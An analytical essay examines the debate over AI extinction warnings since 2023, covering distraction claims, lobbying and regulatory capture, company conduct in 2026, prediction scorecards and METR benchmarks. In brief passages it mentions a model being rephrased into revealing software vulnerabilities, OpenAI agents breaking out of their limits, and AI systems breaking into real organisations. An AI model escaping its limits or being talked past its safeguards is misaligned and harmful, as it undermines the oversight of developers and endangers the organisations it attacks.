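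More importantly, the participants were members of the public, recruited through a website that pays people to take part in studies. An experiment on them cannot show how a news editor chooses between two stories or how a legislator spends a committee's time. A front page has room for only a few stories and a legislative session ends on a set date, whereas someone answering a survey can worry more about one thing without worrying less about anything else.

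Later writers have disagreed about how much the experiments settle. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individual readers, but says that questions about funding, regulation and who sets the agenda remain open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Hoes herself told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which does not rule out that it sometimes does.

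### Surveys before and after a news story

The Existential Risk Observatory tested real news items in April 2023, while coverage was growing. The group campaigns to make the public more aware of existential risk, so it is not a neutral party. It showed 350 Americans one of seven articles and videos, with 50 people per item, and asked the same questions before and after. In one question, people had to name and rank three events that could cause human extinction in the next century.

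About half of those who read an article from *The Economist* or Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, or watched a CNN or CNBC interview, gave AI more prominence in their second answer, compared with around 30% for two Fox News items. Yudkowsky's article raised the average estimate of the risk the most, by 11 percentage points. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 10.

The Observatory attributes the differences between outlets largely to trust, but with 50 people per item, a gap between 48% and 30% could easily be due to chance. It also describes no control group, and people who answer a question, watch a video about AI and then see the same question again can guess what the researchers hope to find. The surveys support the first half of Hoes and Gilardi's result, that extinction stories make people more worried about extinction. They do not test whether those stories distract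 people from present harms, because none of the reported measures concerns present harms.

The answers participants gave before seeing anything may be more useful. In December 2022, 6.9% of participants mentioned AI among their three possible causes of extinction, and in April 2023 12.3% did. The Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but it is 78%. Even after the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article, about seven in eight participants did not mention AI.

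### What the polls show

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023 and has stayed close to that level, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* reviews surveys of the American public and reports that concern consistently outweighs excitement, though many people say they feel both equally when pollsters offer that answer. *The guarded engagement loop* cites a 2025 report in which only 39% of people in the United States were optimistic about AI.

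The jump in Pew's figures came in the same months as the extinction stories. But millions of people also first used a chatbot in those months and read about job losses and cheating in schools, so the poll can't separate the causes. Pew also asked about AI in general, so the total would not show whether concern about bias fell while concern about everything else rose.

Poll questions about risks to humanity are also hard to interpret. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in mid-May 2023, 61% of Americans agreed that AI poses risks to humanity, and Reuters reported in its headline that AI "threatens humanity's future". But a respondent who was thinking of unemployment or disinformation could also have agreed. The poll also came about two weeks before the extinction statement, so the statement can't explain the result.

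People who want the public to act on AI risk have their own reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more readily when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They also argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. If they are right, extinction stories may be too remote to displace the worries people already have.

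### Space in the news

The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and her colleagues made the claim about news space in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. According to the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, they criticised reporters and technology leaders for emphasising distant disasters, and Jecker suggested that outlets do this to attract clicks. She was most concerned about "what's not being said and where the spotlight isn't".

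Sentences about crime and job losses also became more common after ChatGPT's launch, so the counts described earlier do not show that coverage of present harms disappeared.

That does not refute Jecker, because without the extinction stories, editors might have given present harms even more space or better placement. To find out, researchers could compare outlets that ran the extinction statement prominently on 30 May with similar outlets that barely mentioned it, and count each group's stories about bias, surveillance and labour over the following weeks. Until then, the claim about news space is plausible but untested.

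### Laws and grants

Many of the critics were most concerned about the effect on policy. Hanna and Bender wrote that company research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that putting hypothetical harms first shifts money and legislative attention.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the reasoning as a formal argument. The argument is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies direct public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet, and that these effects distract from present harms. They ask whether each effect is real, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms. They conclude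 that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept there may be some trade-offs. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

They rely partly on evidence that Grunewald, a researcher in AI governance, collected in late 2023. He looked at four kinds of data:

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. Members of Congress had introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and transparency.
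- **Searches.** Google searches for most critics and their organisations held steady or rose after the spring of 2023. In a simple statistical model, more interest in existential risk went with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.
- **Followers.** Well-known critics gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of extinction stories.
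- **Funding.** The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

Grunewald thought each of these was weak evidence alone. All of them are also hard to interpret because interest in everything to do with AI grew in 2023. If ChatGPT would have doubled grants for work on bias, and extinction stories cut that increase to 50%, grants would still have risen. The search model is meant to allow for general interest in AI, but Grunewald acknowledged that it almost certainly leaves out other causes. The follower counts also may not reflect attention to present harms, because reporters covering the extinction statement needed someone to disagree with it and often called Bender or Whittaker. That made the critics better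 known, but through articles about extinction rather than present harms such as wrongful arrests.

British policy fits the critics' account better. The government gave £100 million to the taskforce under Ian Hogarth, which became the AI Safety Institute. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle the other harms. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. By then ministers were talking more about crime and national security than extinction, so the change only partly supports the distraction hypothesis. There is also no way to know whether the £100 million would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination.

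California legislators debated bills on both present and future AI harms in the same session. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues take this as evidence that politicians can attend to present harms while rejecting proposals about future ones. The example is fair, but the legislature had spent months on the bill he vetoed, and critics say extinction talk uses up time, among other resources.

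### How large are the risks?

By the time he published his evidence, Grunewald had come to doubt that the question was worth much effort. He thought the two sides were arguing about attention because they disagreed about how likely and how large the risks are. If everyone agreed that AI had a one in ten chance of killing all humans within a few decades, nobody would call the subject a distraction, and if they agreed that the chance was negligible, nobody would want ministers to spend time on it.

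Price, a philosopher who helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues that the size of the possible loss matters even when people disagree about its probability, because the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before it is safe to ignore. As a crude comparison, he suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and says an acceptable risk to the whole species would have to be lower still. He considers the dismissal by *Nature*'s editors close to reckless because they could not have known that the risk was that low.

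That is a good argument against ignoring the risk of extinction, but it does not establish how much attention the risk should get. Price wants the same people to work on near and distant risks together, which is possible for many policies. The pause letter asked for independent audits and legal liability, while its critics at the Distributed AI Research Institute wanted companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products do. A regulator with the power to inspect AI companies could pursue all of these. Other measures address only near or only distant risks. As Swoboda and colleagues note, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction, so an agency that can afford only one project would still have to choose.

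## Whose interests did extinction stories serve?

Many critics who called extinction talk a distraction also thought someone benefited from it, but they disagreed about who. Some accused AI companies of using fear to advertise their products, or to get laws that would shut out competitors. Others accused campaigners and journalists of frightening the public into stifling a useful technology. The evidence is strongest on lobbying. In 2023 OpenAI asked for strict rules on future AI systems, after lobbying against strict rules for its existing ones. There is much less evidence that fear of extinction helped anyone sell AI.

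### Does fear sell AI?

In *Afraid of AI?*, a Los Angeles Times column from late March 2023, Brian Merchant argued that OpenAI's chief executive had a commercial reason to keep telling the public he was worried about his own product. Merchant's argument was that OpenAI was selling power, so frightening claims helped attract customers. They made people curious enough to try ChatGPT and, more importantly, made large firms afraid of falling behind. He expected OpenAI to earn most of its money from such firms, not from people paying $20 a month. He cited the historian David Noble's work on factories in the 1970s and 1980s, where managers often automated because they expected their competitors to do so, whether or not the machines were useful.

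Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies technology journalism, put it more briefly in Techdirt: "The paranoia is the marketing." *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) gives the example of a *New York Times* profile of Anthropic, whose employees worried obsessively about doom. The profile also explained the company's method for making a chatbot behave, and came out on the day Anthropic launched Claude 2. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes a similar point about GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker. OpenAI chose to publish that story and left out the human testers' help. But the same document listed the model's failures, which an advertiser would probably have omitted.

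Merchant's reasoning fits claims about jobs much better than claims about extinction. OpenAI had just released a paper estimating that about 19% of jobs could have at least half their tasks exposed to language models. A manager who believes that has a reason to buy the software before a competitor does, but the possibility that a later system will kill everyone gives the manager no reason to buy anything. Merchant offers no sales figures or customer surveys for either kind of claim.

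Critics have also changed their minds about which message is the sales pitch. *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* (Olson, 2026) argued in April that talk of existential risk had gone out of fashion and that executives now sold AI by predicting mass unemployment. Altman and Amodei then played down job losses as their companies prepared to go public. Technology Magazine's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei Reverse Job Doom Narrative* explained this as salesmanship too, because large investors like stability. If alarm and reassurance both count as marketing, nothing a company says can count against the theory that its warnings are a sales pitch. The theory can only be tested by looking at what companies do when acting on their warnings would cost them money.

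### Rules that would shut out rivals

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), published the same day as the extinction statement, argued that the greatest dangers of a technology have usually come from the people who control it. The three writers thought people misusing AI would become a threat long before AI systems acting on their own. They also argued that the executives who had signed the statement were in the best position to gain wealth and power from AI, and that the rules those executives had proposed would strengthen that position. Techdirt's *It’s Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking About What Could Go Wrong* compared the situation to the privacy scandals at Facebook, after which many reformers wanted the company to guard people's data more closely instead of giving users control of it.

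Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. If a licence to train large models cost $5 million a year in audits and lawyers, a company with annual revenue of $1 billion would spend 0.5% of it on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $5 million would spend all of it. Volunteers who release an open-weight model have no revenue, and they can't recall the copies if a regulator objects.

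In October 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source software. The same month, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. LeCun had an interest too, since his employer, Meta, gave its models away and stood to lose a lot from rules against doing so.

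OpenAI's public proposals only partly fit the charge. In May 2023, a few days after Altman had asked senators to introduce licences, the company called for an international authority over future superintelligent systems. According to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), the authority would be modelled on the United Nations nuclear watchdog and could limit how fast AI capabilities grew. But OpenAI also wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build less capable models without licences or audits. That exemption would have protected most small competitors and also covered the products OpenAI was selling.

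The European Union was meanwhile drafting the AI Act, which would apply to existing products and place strict duties, such as human oversight and traceability, on any system it classed as "high risk". For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used freedom of information requests to obtain a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022. The company argued that GPT-3 was "not a high-risk system" by itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. It asked legislators to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images could pass for human work, and to exempt uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to put the heaviest duties on businesses that apply a general model to a risky task, rather than on the model's developer.

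The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave OpenAI much of what it wanted. It omitted the amendment and gave developers of large general models a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training data. Perrigo does not show that OpenAI's paper caused these changes, though one policy analyst he interviewed thought an exemption added later "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The company told him that policymakers had asked for its comments and that it supported the law's goals.

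OpenAI sent its paper two months before it released ChatGPT, so the paper does not show the company privately contradicting what it said in public the following year. Altman's remarks are more awkward for him. In May 2023, the month of the Senate hearing and the extinction statement, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. Someone could sincerely believe that GPT-3 was harmless and that superintelligence would be deadly, but that belief is also convenient for a company, because complying with rules on machines that don't exist yet costs it nothing.

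In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, which applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Center for AI Safety had helped to draft it, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic decided, after amendments, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. If the largest companies had been using the fear of extinction to get strict laws against their rivals, more of them would probably have supported this bill.

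### Campaigners, donors and the press

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues are best known for the opposite complaint. They define a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology, and say that people who spread one use scare tactics instead of reasoned argument. They accept that AI can cause real harm but fear that frightened legislators will ban or delay useful inventions. As evidence of a political effect, they report that AI bills in US state legislatures rose from over 90 in mid-2023 to nearly 600 by April 2024. However, most bills never become law, and these covered all AI topics, so the total is weak evidence for the effect of extinction stories.

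Their signs of a technopanic include religious language, references to *The Terminator* and calls for sweeping controls. Most of these concern tone. Someone who had correctly identified a danger to the whole species would probably call for sweeping controls too, so the list can't be used to distinguish panic from justified alarm.

The argument is more convincing about journalists. It cites the technology reporter Paris Martineau, who blamed falling advertising revenue, small newsrooms and the need for search traffic. A reporter with an hour to write a story about AI will often use the most dramatic claim available, even if no company or campaigner is promoting it.

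Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also trace who paid for the two best-known warnings of 2023:

| Organisation | What it published | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | The pause letter | Elon Musk until 2021, then $665.8 million in a joke cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum |
| Center for AI Safety | The extinction statement | Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna (in 2022) |

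Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on the field. Some donors had also invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large investment round, and Moskovitz was another early backer. Musk had registered xAI about two weeks before the date on the pause letter, and the halt proposed in the letter would have given him time to catch up.

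These grants help to explain why two small organisations were ready to gather signatures and brief reporters in the spring of 2023, but not why people signed. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite interviews with early signatories of the pause letter, most of whom did not expect the apocalypse that parts of it described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter.

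Wilcox (2026), in the hostile opinion column *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, adds that Moskovitz helps to fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has placed fellows at newspapers including the *Guardian*. That funding is relevant, but a fellowship does not prove that a donor shaped an article, and staff reporters such as Kevin Roose and Cade Metz wrote several of the most influential stories of 2023. The critics have interests too, as Thierer and Barkley worked for policy institutes that favour light regulation of technology.

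Marc Andreessen, who also wanted light regulation, attributed the warnings about AI to both sincere and selfish motives. In "Why AI Will Save the World", he borrowed an economist's account of Prohibition, in which Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because they sold illegal alcohol. In his version, the Baptists are people who honestly fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who want the government to protect them from competition. His own firm invests in start-ups that such protection would hurt.

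### Critics who contradict one another

Andreessen and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's top AI adviser, think companies talk about catastrophe to obtain regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares the same talk to the tobacco industry's efforts to avoid regulation. Cigarette makers responded to evidence against smoking by asking for more research, and he says AI companies respond to evidence of present harm by flooding the debate with future risks. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, Bender similarly called the extinction statement "a media stunt".

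Both sides could be right if companies wanted rules for future systems or for their rivals, but not for their current products. OpenAI's conduct in Brussels fits that description fairly well, while its opposition to the California bill fits only the part about not wanting rules for current products.

The advertising and technopanic charges are harder to reconcile. If warnings of extinction attract customers, they are not holding back the industry, or at least not the companies that give the warnings. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues make both charges in one paper, accusing companies of "AI Panic Marketing" and campaigners of "Panic-as-a-Business", but customers and legislators hear both groups. Critics also disagree about AI's capabilities. Bender thinks the extinction statement made AI look far more powerful than it is, while Andreessen expects AI to tutor every child on Earth.

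Critics who focus on interests can also misstate who holds which view. Bareis and colleagues name Andreessen among the people who helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, although he spent 2023 attacking the idea. Their complaint about the academic literature is better founded, since they reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found that few considered the power of large technology companies.

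### People with nothing to sell

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander answered all the commercial explanations together in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He argues that researchers without ties to the big companies are just as worried as those who have them, and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. The remark by Altman that Blumenthal quoted at the Senate hearing, for example, dates from February 2015, ten months before Altman and others announced OpenAI. Turing gave his warning in 1951, before there were any AI companies.

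Hinton answered Ng similarly in 2023, by pointing to his departure from Google. The professors who signed the extinction statement had no AI products to sell either, though some may have hoped for research grants.

This rules out the idea that companies invented the extinction claim. But executives can sincerely hold an old belief and still repeat it more often when doing so helps them. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* observed that Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced cryptocurrency executive, got publicity from warning about AI and might also have believed what they said. Alexander is therefore too confident in calling all the commercial explanations "clearly false".

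A motive is a reason to check a claim, but it does not settle whether the claim is true. Tobacco companies had a financial motive to deny that smoking causes cancer, but it was medical evidence that proved them wrong. An executive who gains from saying that AI could kill everyone may be right, and so may an investor who gains from denying it.

### What the companies did in 2026

One would expect a company that believes its own warnings to sometimes accept a loss because of them, and a company that uses them as marketing to keep issuing them while avoiding anything expensive. But executives may also be sincere and keep building AI because they think a careful company that stops alone will only hand the lead to a careless one.

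| Event in 2026 | If the warnings are sincere, one would expect | If they are marketing, one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | The pledge to survive, unless the company thinks stopping alone is useless | The pledge to go once it becomes expensive |
| June: Anthropic suggests a worldwide slowdown | The timing to follow new signs of danger | The timing to suit investors |
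| August and September: OpenAI pauses training and shelves a release | Costly delays when safeguards fail | Products to arrive on schedule |
| September: companies sign a voluntary accord | Signatures, then requests for something stronger | Signatures and nothing more |

Anthropic had promised to stop developing models if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to The Star, its revised policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Both cynics and people who took the third possibility seriously would have predicted this change.

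The June proposal looks worse for the company. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that Anthropic published it days after filing confidentially to sell shares. The slowdown would happen only if no competitor used it to get ahead, which few people thought was achievable soon. Within about a week, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which it described as its most capable public model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. Gary Marcus told the news agency AFP that both companies' talk of slowing down sounded like "pre-IPO marketing".

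A reputation for danger hurt Anthropic three days after the launch, when the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline. Roytburg (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had reportedly got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Anthropic called the flaws minor and sent staff to Washington to argue against the order. Investors now had to consider that the government could shut down the company's main product overnight.

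The order is also the best example for those who fear a technopanic, although the officials were worried about hacking, not extinction. Dozens of security executives protested that any model able to write secure code could do the same, and one warned that the ban would hurt defenders as well as attackers.

OpenAI's pauses cost it more than any statement did. In August the company said it had paused some of its pre-release training for two weeks, and according to its *Path to Astra* (2026) it did not start its largest planned training run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models in September, and Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The pauses count against the idea that the danger is only a sales pitch. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI's leaders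 fear extinction, because they followed incidents in which its agents had broken out of their limits, and any company might stop work after that to avoid lawsuits.

On 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman agreed within hours. On 29 September, the leading companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal means of enforcement, so a company could sign it whether it was worried or cynical.

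On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI called for further limits on AI development. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, describes an essay in which Amodei proposed compulsory audits, a 60-to-90-day wait before a company uses a new model to develop the next, and government power to block training or releases. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because large companies can absorb the fixed costs and small ones cannot.

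His objection is reasonable for the audits. The waiting period would probably most burden the companies that rely most on their own models to build new ones, such as Anthropic. Brockman's position is harder to interpret because he had helped fund Leading the Future, a political group set up in 2025 to oppose strict AI laws. Congress had passed none of these proposals by the time the essays appeared, so neither company had yet had to follow the rules it was asking for.

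If fear was ever good publicity for the laboratories, it had become risky by September, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that they feared a public backlash and losing control of the politics. It also pointed out that their staff see new models weeks before anyone else, so outsiders often can't check whether a warning is justified.

Campaigners had turned on Anthropic as well. According to Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a commentary hostile to both sides, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Dan Hendrycks and others signed a statement in November, just before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accused the company of using its reputation for safety to gain money and power. Three years earlier, Hendrycks had collected Amodei's signature for the extinction statement.

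## How have the predictions made in 2023 fared?

People with an interest in a claim can still be right, so the warnings and dismissals of 2023 are more fairly judged by what has happened since. By December 2026, those who had expected AI to keep improving quickly rather than level off had mostly been right about the first three years. The claim that AI will kill everyone is no easier to judge than it was in 2023, because its best-known proponents gave no date. AI has begun to speed up its own development, though probably not yet in the self-sustaining way that a Singularity requires.

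### Twelve claims and their results

The claims in the table come from well-known people in both camps and are not a random sample. Most come from interviews, debates or posts, so their wording is often loose.

| Who and when | What they claimed | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan Caplan, economist, January 2023 | Bet that no AI would get A grades on five of six of his exams | January 2029 | Looks lost: GPT-4 got an A on one exam within two months |
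| Yann LeCun, New York University debate, March 2023 | In five years "nobody in their right mind" would use models that write one word after another | March 2028 | Not due, but such models still dominate |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, *TIME*, March 2023 | "Literally everyone on Earth will die" if somebody builds a superhuman AI under current conditions | None | Cannot be judged: nobody has built one |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Twitter, May 2023 | On AI overtaking people: "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence" | 2028 to 2043 | Not due |
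| Emad Mostaque, head of Stability AI, July 2023 | "No programmers in five years" | July 2028 | Not due: AI writes much of the code, but companies still employ programmers |
| Dario Amodei, US Senate, July 2023 | Without safeguards, AI might "fill in all the missing pieces" for a biological attack in two to three years | July 2026 | Partly borne out |
| Dario Amodei, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, August 2023 | In an hour's conversation, AI could seem like "a generally well educated human" in two or three years | August 2026 | Arguably met, though nobody agreed a test |
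| Gary Marcus, newsletter, August 2023 | Generative AI might be "a dud" and face a "massive, gut-wrenching correction" | None | Has not happened |
| Bill Gates, *Handelsblatt*, October 2023 | GPT technology had reached a plateau, and GPT-5 would not be much better than GPT-4 | Release of GPT-5 | Wrong |
| CCS Insight, market research firm, October 2023 | Generative AI would get a "cold shower" | End of 2024 | Wrong |
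| Elon Musk, *New York Times* DealBook Summit, November 2023 | AI would write a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's, or discover new physics, in "less than three years" | November 2026 | Disputed: strong results in mathematics, no agreed example in fiction or physics |
| Ray Kurzweil, dates set in 2005 and unchanged in 2023 | Human-level AI by 2029, the Singularity in 2045 | 2029 and 2045 | Not due |

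The two dated claims that progress or demand was about to stall did worst. Gates was wrong about progress, as he admitted he might be. GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete programming tasks about sixty times as long as those GPT-4 could manage. CCS Insight expected the cost and risk of generative AI to cool enthusiasm in 2024, but AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to data cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

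Marcus has a better case than the investors who ignored him might admit. The same paper mentions a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten had noticed no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. Although the correction he thought possible has not come, most of the economic benefits that would justify the prices investors paid have not appeared either.

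Amodei's claim about conversation is the easiest to accept, though it is also the hardest to verify. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When GPT-4.5 had been told to play a particular character, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Five minutes is much shorter than the hour in Amodei's claim, but few people who use 2026 models would say the models seem uneducated.

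Amodei's claim about biological attacks applied only if nobody put appropriate safeguards in place. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic training make a weapon. In June 2026 it wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although it did not think the model could help anyone create a new kind of weapon. These are Anthropic's own judgements, and they suggest that by Amodei's deadline the danger he described was real for skilled groups but unproven for the wider range of attackers he had in mind.

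Warnings are hard to score because people act on them, and a warning that led to good precautions may later look false. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that writers of AI scenarios usually assume a society that sees disaster approaching and doesn't change its behavior. He uses "social singularity" for a break in social life that people bring about by expecting a technological one, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing it will fail. A forecaster could excuse any failed prediction by saying that people heeded the warning, so that defense needs separate evidence that the danger existed, such as tests of a model without its safeguards.

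Yudkowsky's and Hinton's claims matter most to the argument over extinction, and the last three years have not tested them. Fisher and Severini report that Hinton attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood, and described himself as "mildly depressed".

### From minutes to a working week

METR, whose testers had earlier helped GPT-4 find its TaskRabbit worker, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress since 2023. It gives AI models tasks, mostly in programming, and records how long skilled people take on each. A model usually succeeds at tasks that people finish quickly and fails at longer ones. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. If a model completes most ten-minute tasks, about half of two-hour tasks and hardly any eight-hour tasks, its time horizon is two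 hours.

| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

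The first four figures come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, a table METR published in January 2026. Two months later, METR corrected an error that had inflated the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, because it had too few long ones. Adding more is expensive, since having two people each attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks means paying for 3,200 hours of skilled work.

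In November 2026 METR released a harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) announced it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week comes from this set, and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the time horizon grew almost 700-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, doubling every four and a half months. The comparison is rough because METR measured the two models on different tasks and had to estimate how long people would need for the longest ones.

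On other tests the change was even more abrupt. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a collection of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps private, so that models can't learn the answers. When Epoch introduced it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all the FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of the 43 and later solved that one too, as QbitAI reported in September in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

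ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to be difficult for a different reason, which is that its small video games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The best AI score was 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, and about 30% in July. In September the foundation gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the same supporting software the foundation used for every other model, and 99.9% with software that had features OpenAI had designed to help it keep track of a long game. The lower score is the one to compare with other companies' models, and it is more than a hundred times the best score from six months earlier.

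These results rule out a plateau in what the tests measure, but not necessarily in other abilities. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so companies can train a model on millions of attempts. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people on social media for treating a chart about software tasks as evidence that AI will soon replace office workers in general.

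METR's own update supports the objection. METR asked AI models to design new tests for its researchers, who judged none of the designs useful. It also asked the models to grade philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said this did not surprise him, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

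AI agents' results on real work are less impressive than their test results. In November, OpenAI published figures on how often its programming agents (AI systems that carry out a task in many steps) finished research tasks for its staff without help. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They did well at monitoring training runs (79%) and badly at writing the software that serves models to users (25%). OpenAI warned that employees may have given the agents different work as the models improved.

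By this record, agents at OpenAI succeed half the time on tasks of perhaps two or three hours, compared with tasks of a working week on METR's test. The difference is larger at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents reach that rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, tens of times shorter than forecasters had inferred from test scores. Part of the difference arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and someone who knows the code well might finish up to ten times faster. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Even so, the agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and the autumn, which suggests that progress has not plateaued.

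### Agents that left their tests

In 2023 there was no known case of an AI system breaking into a real organisation against its developer's wishes. In 2026 there were several, and the AI companies themselves disclosed most of them.

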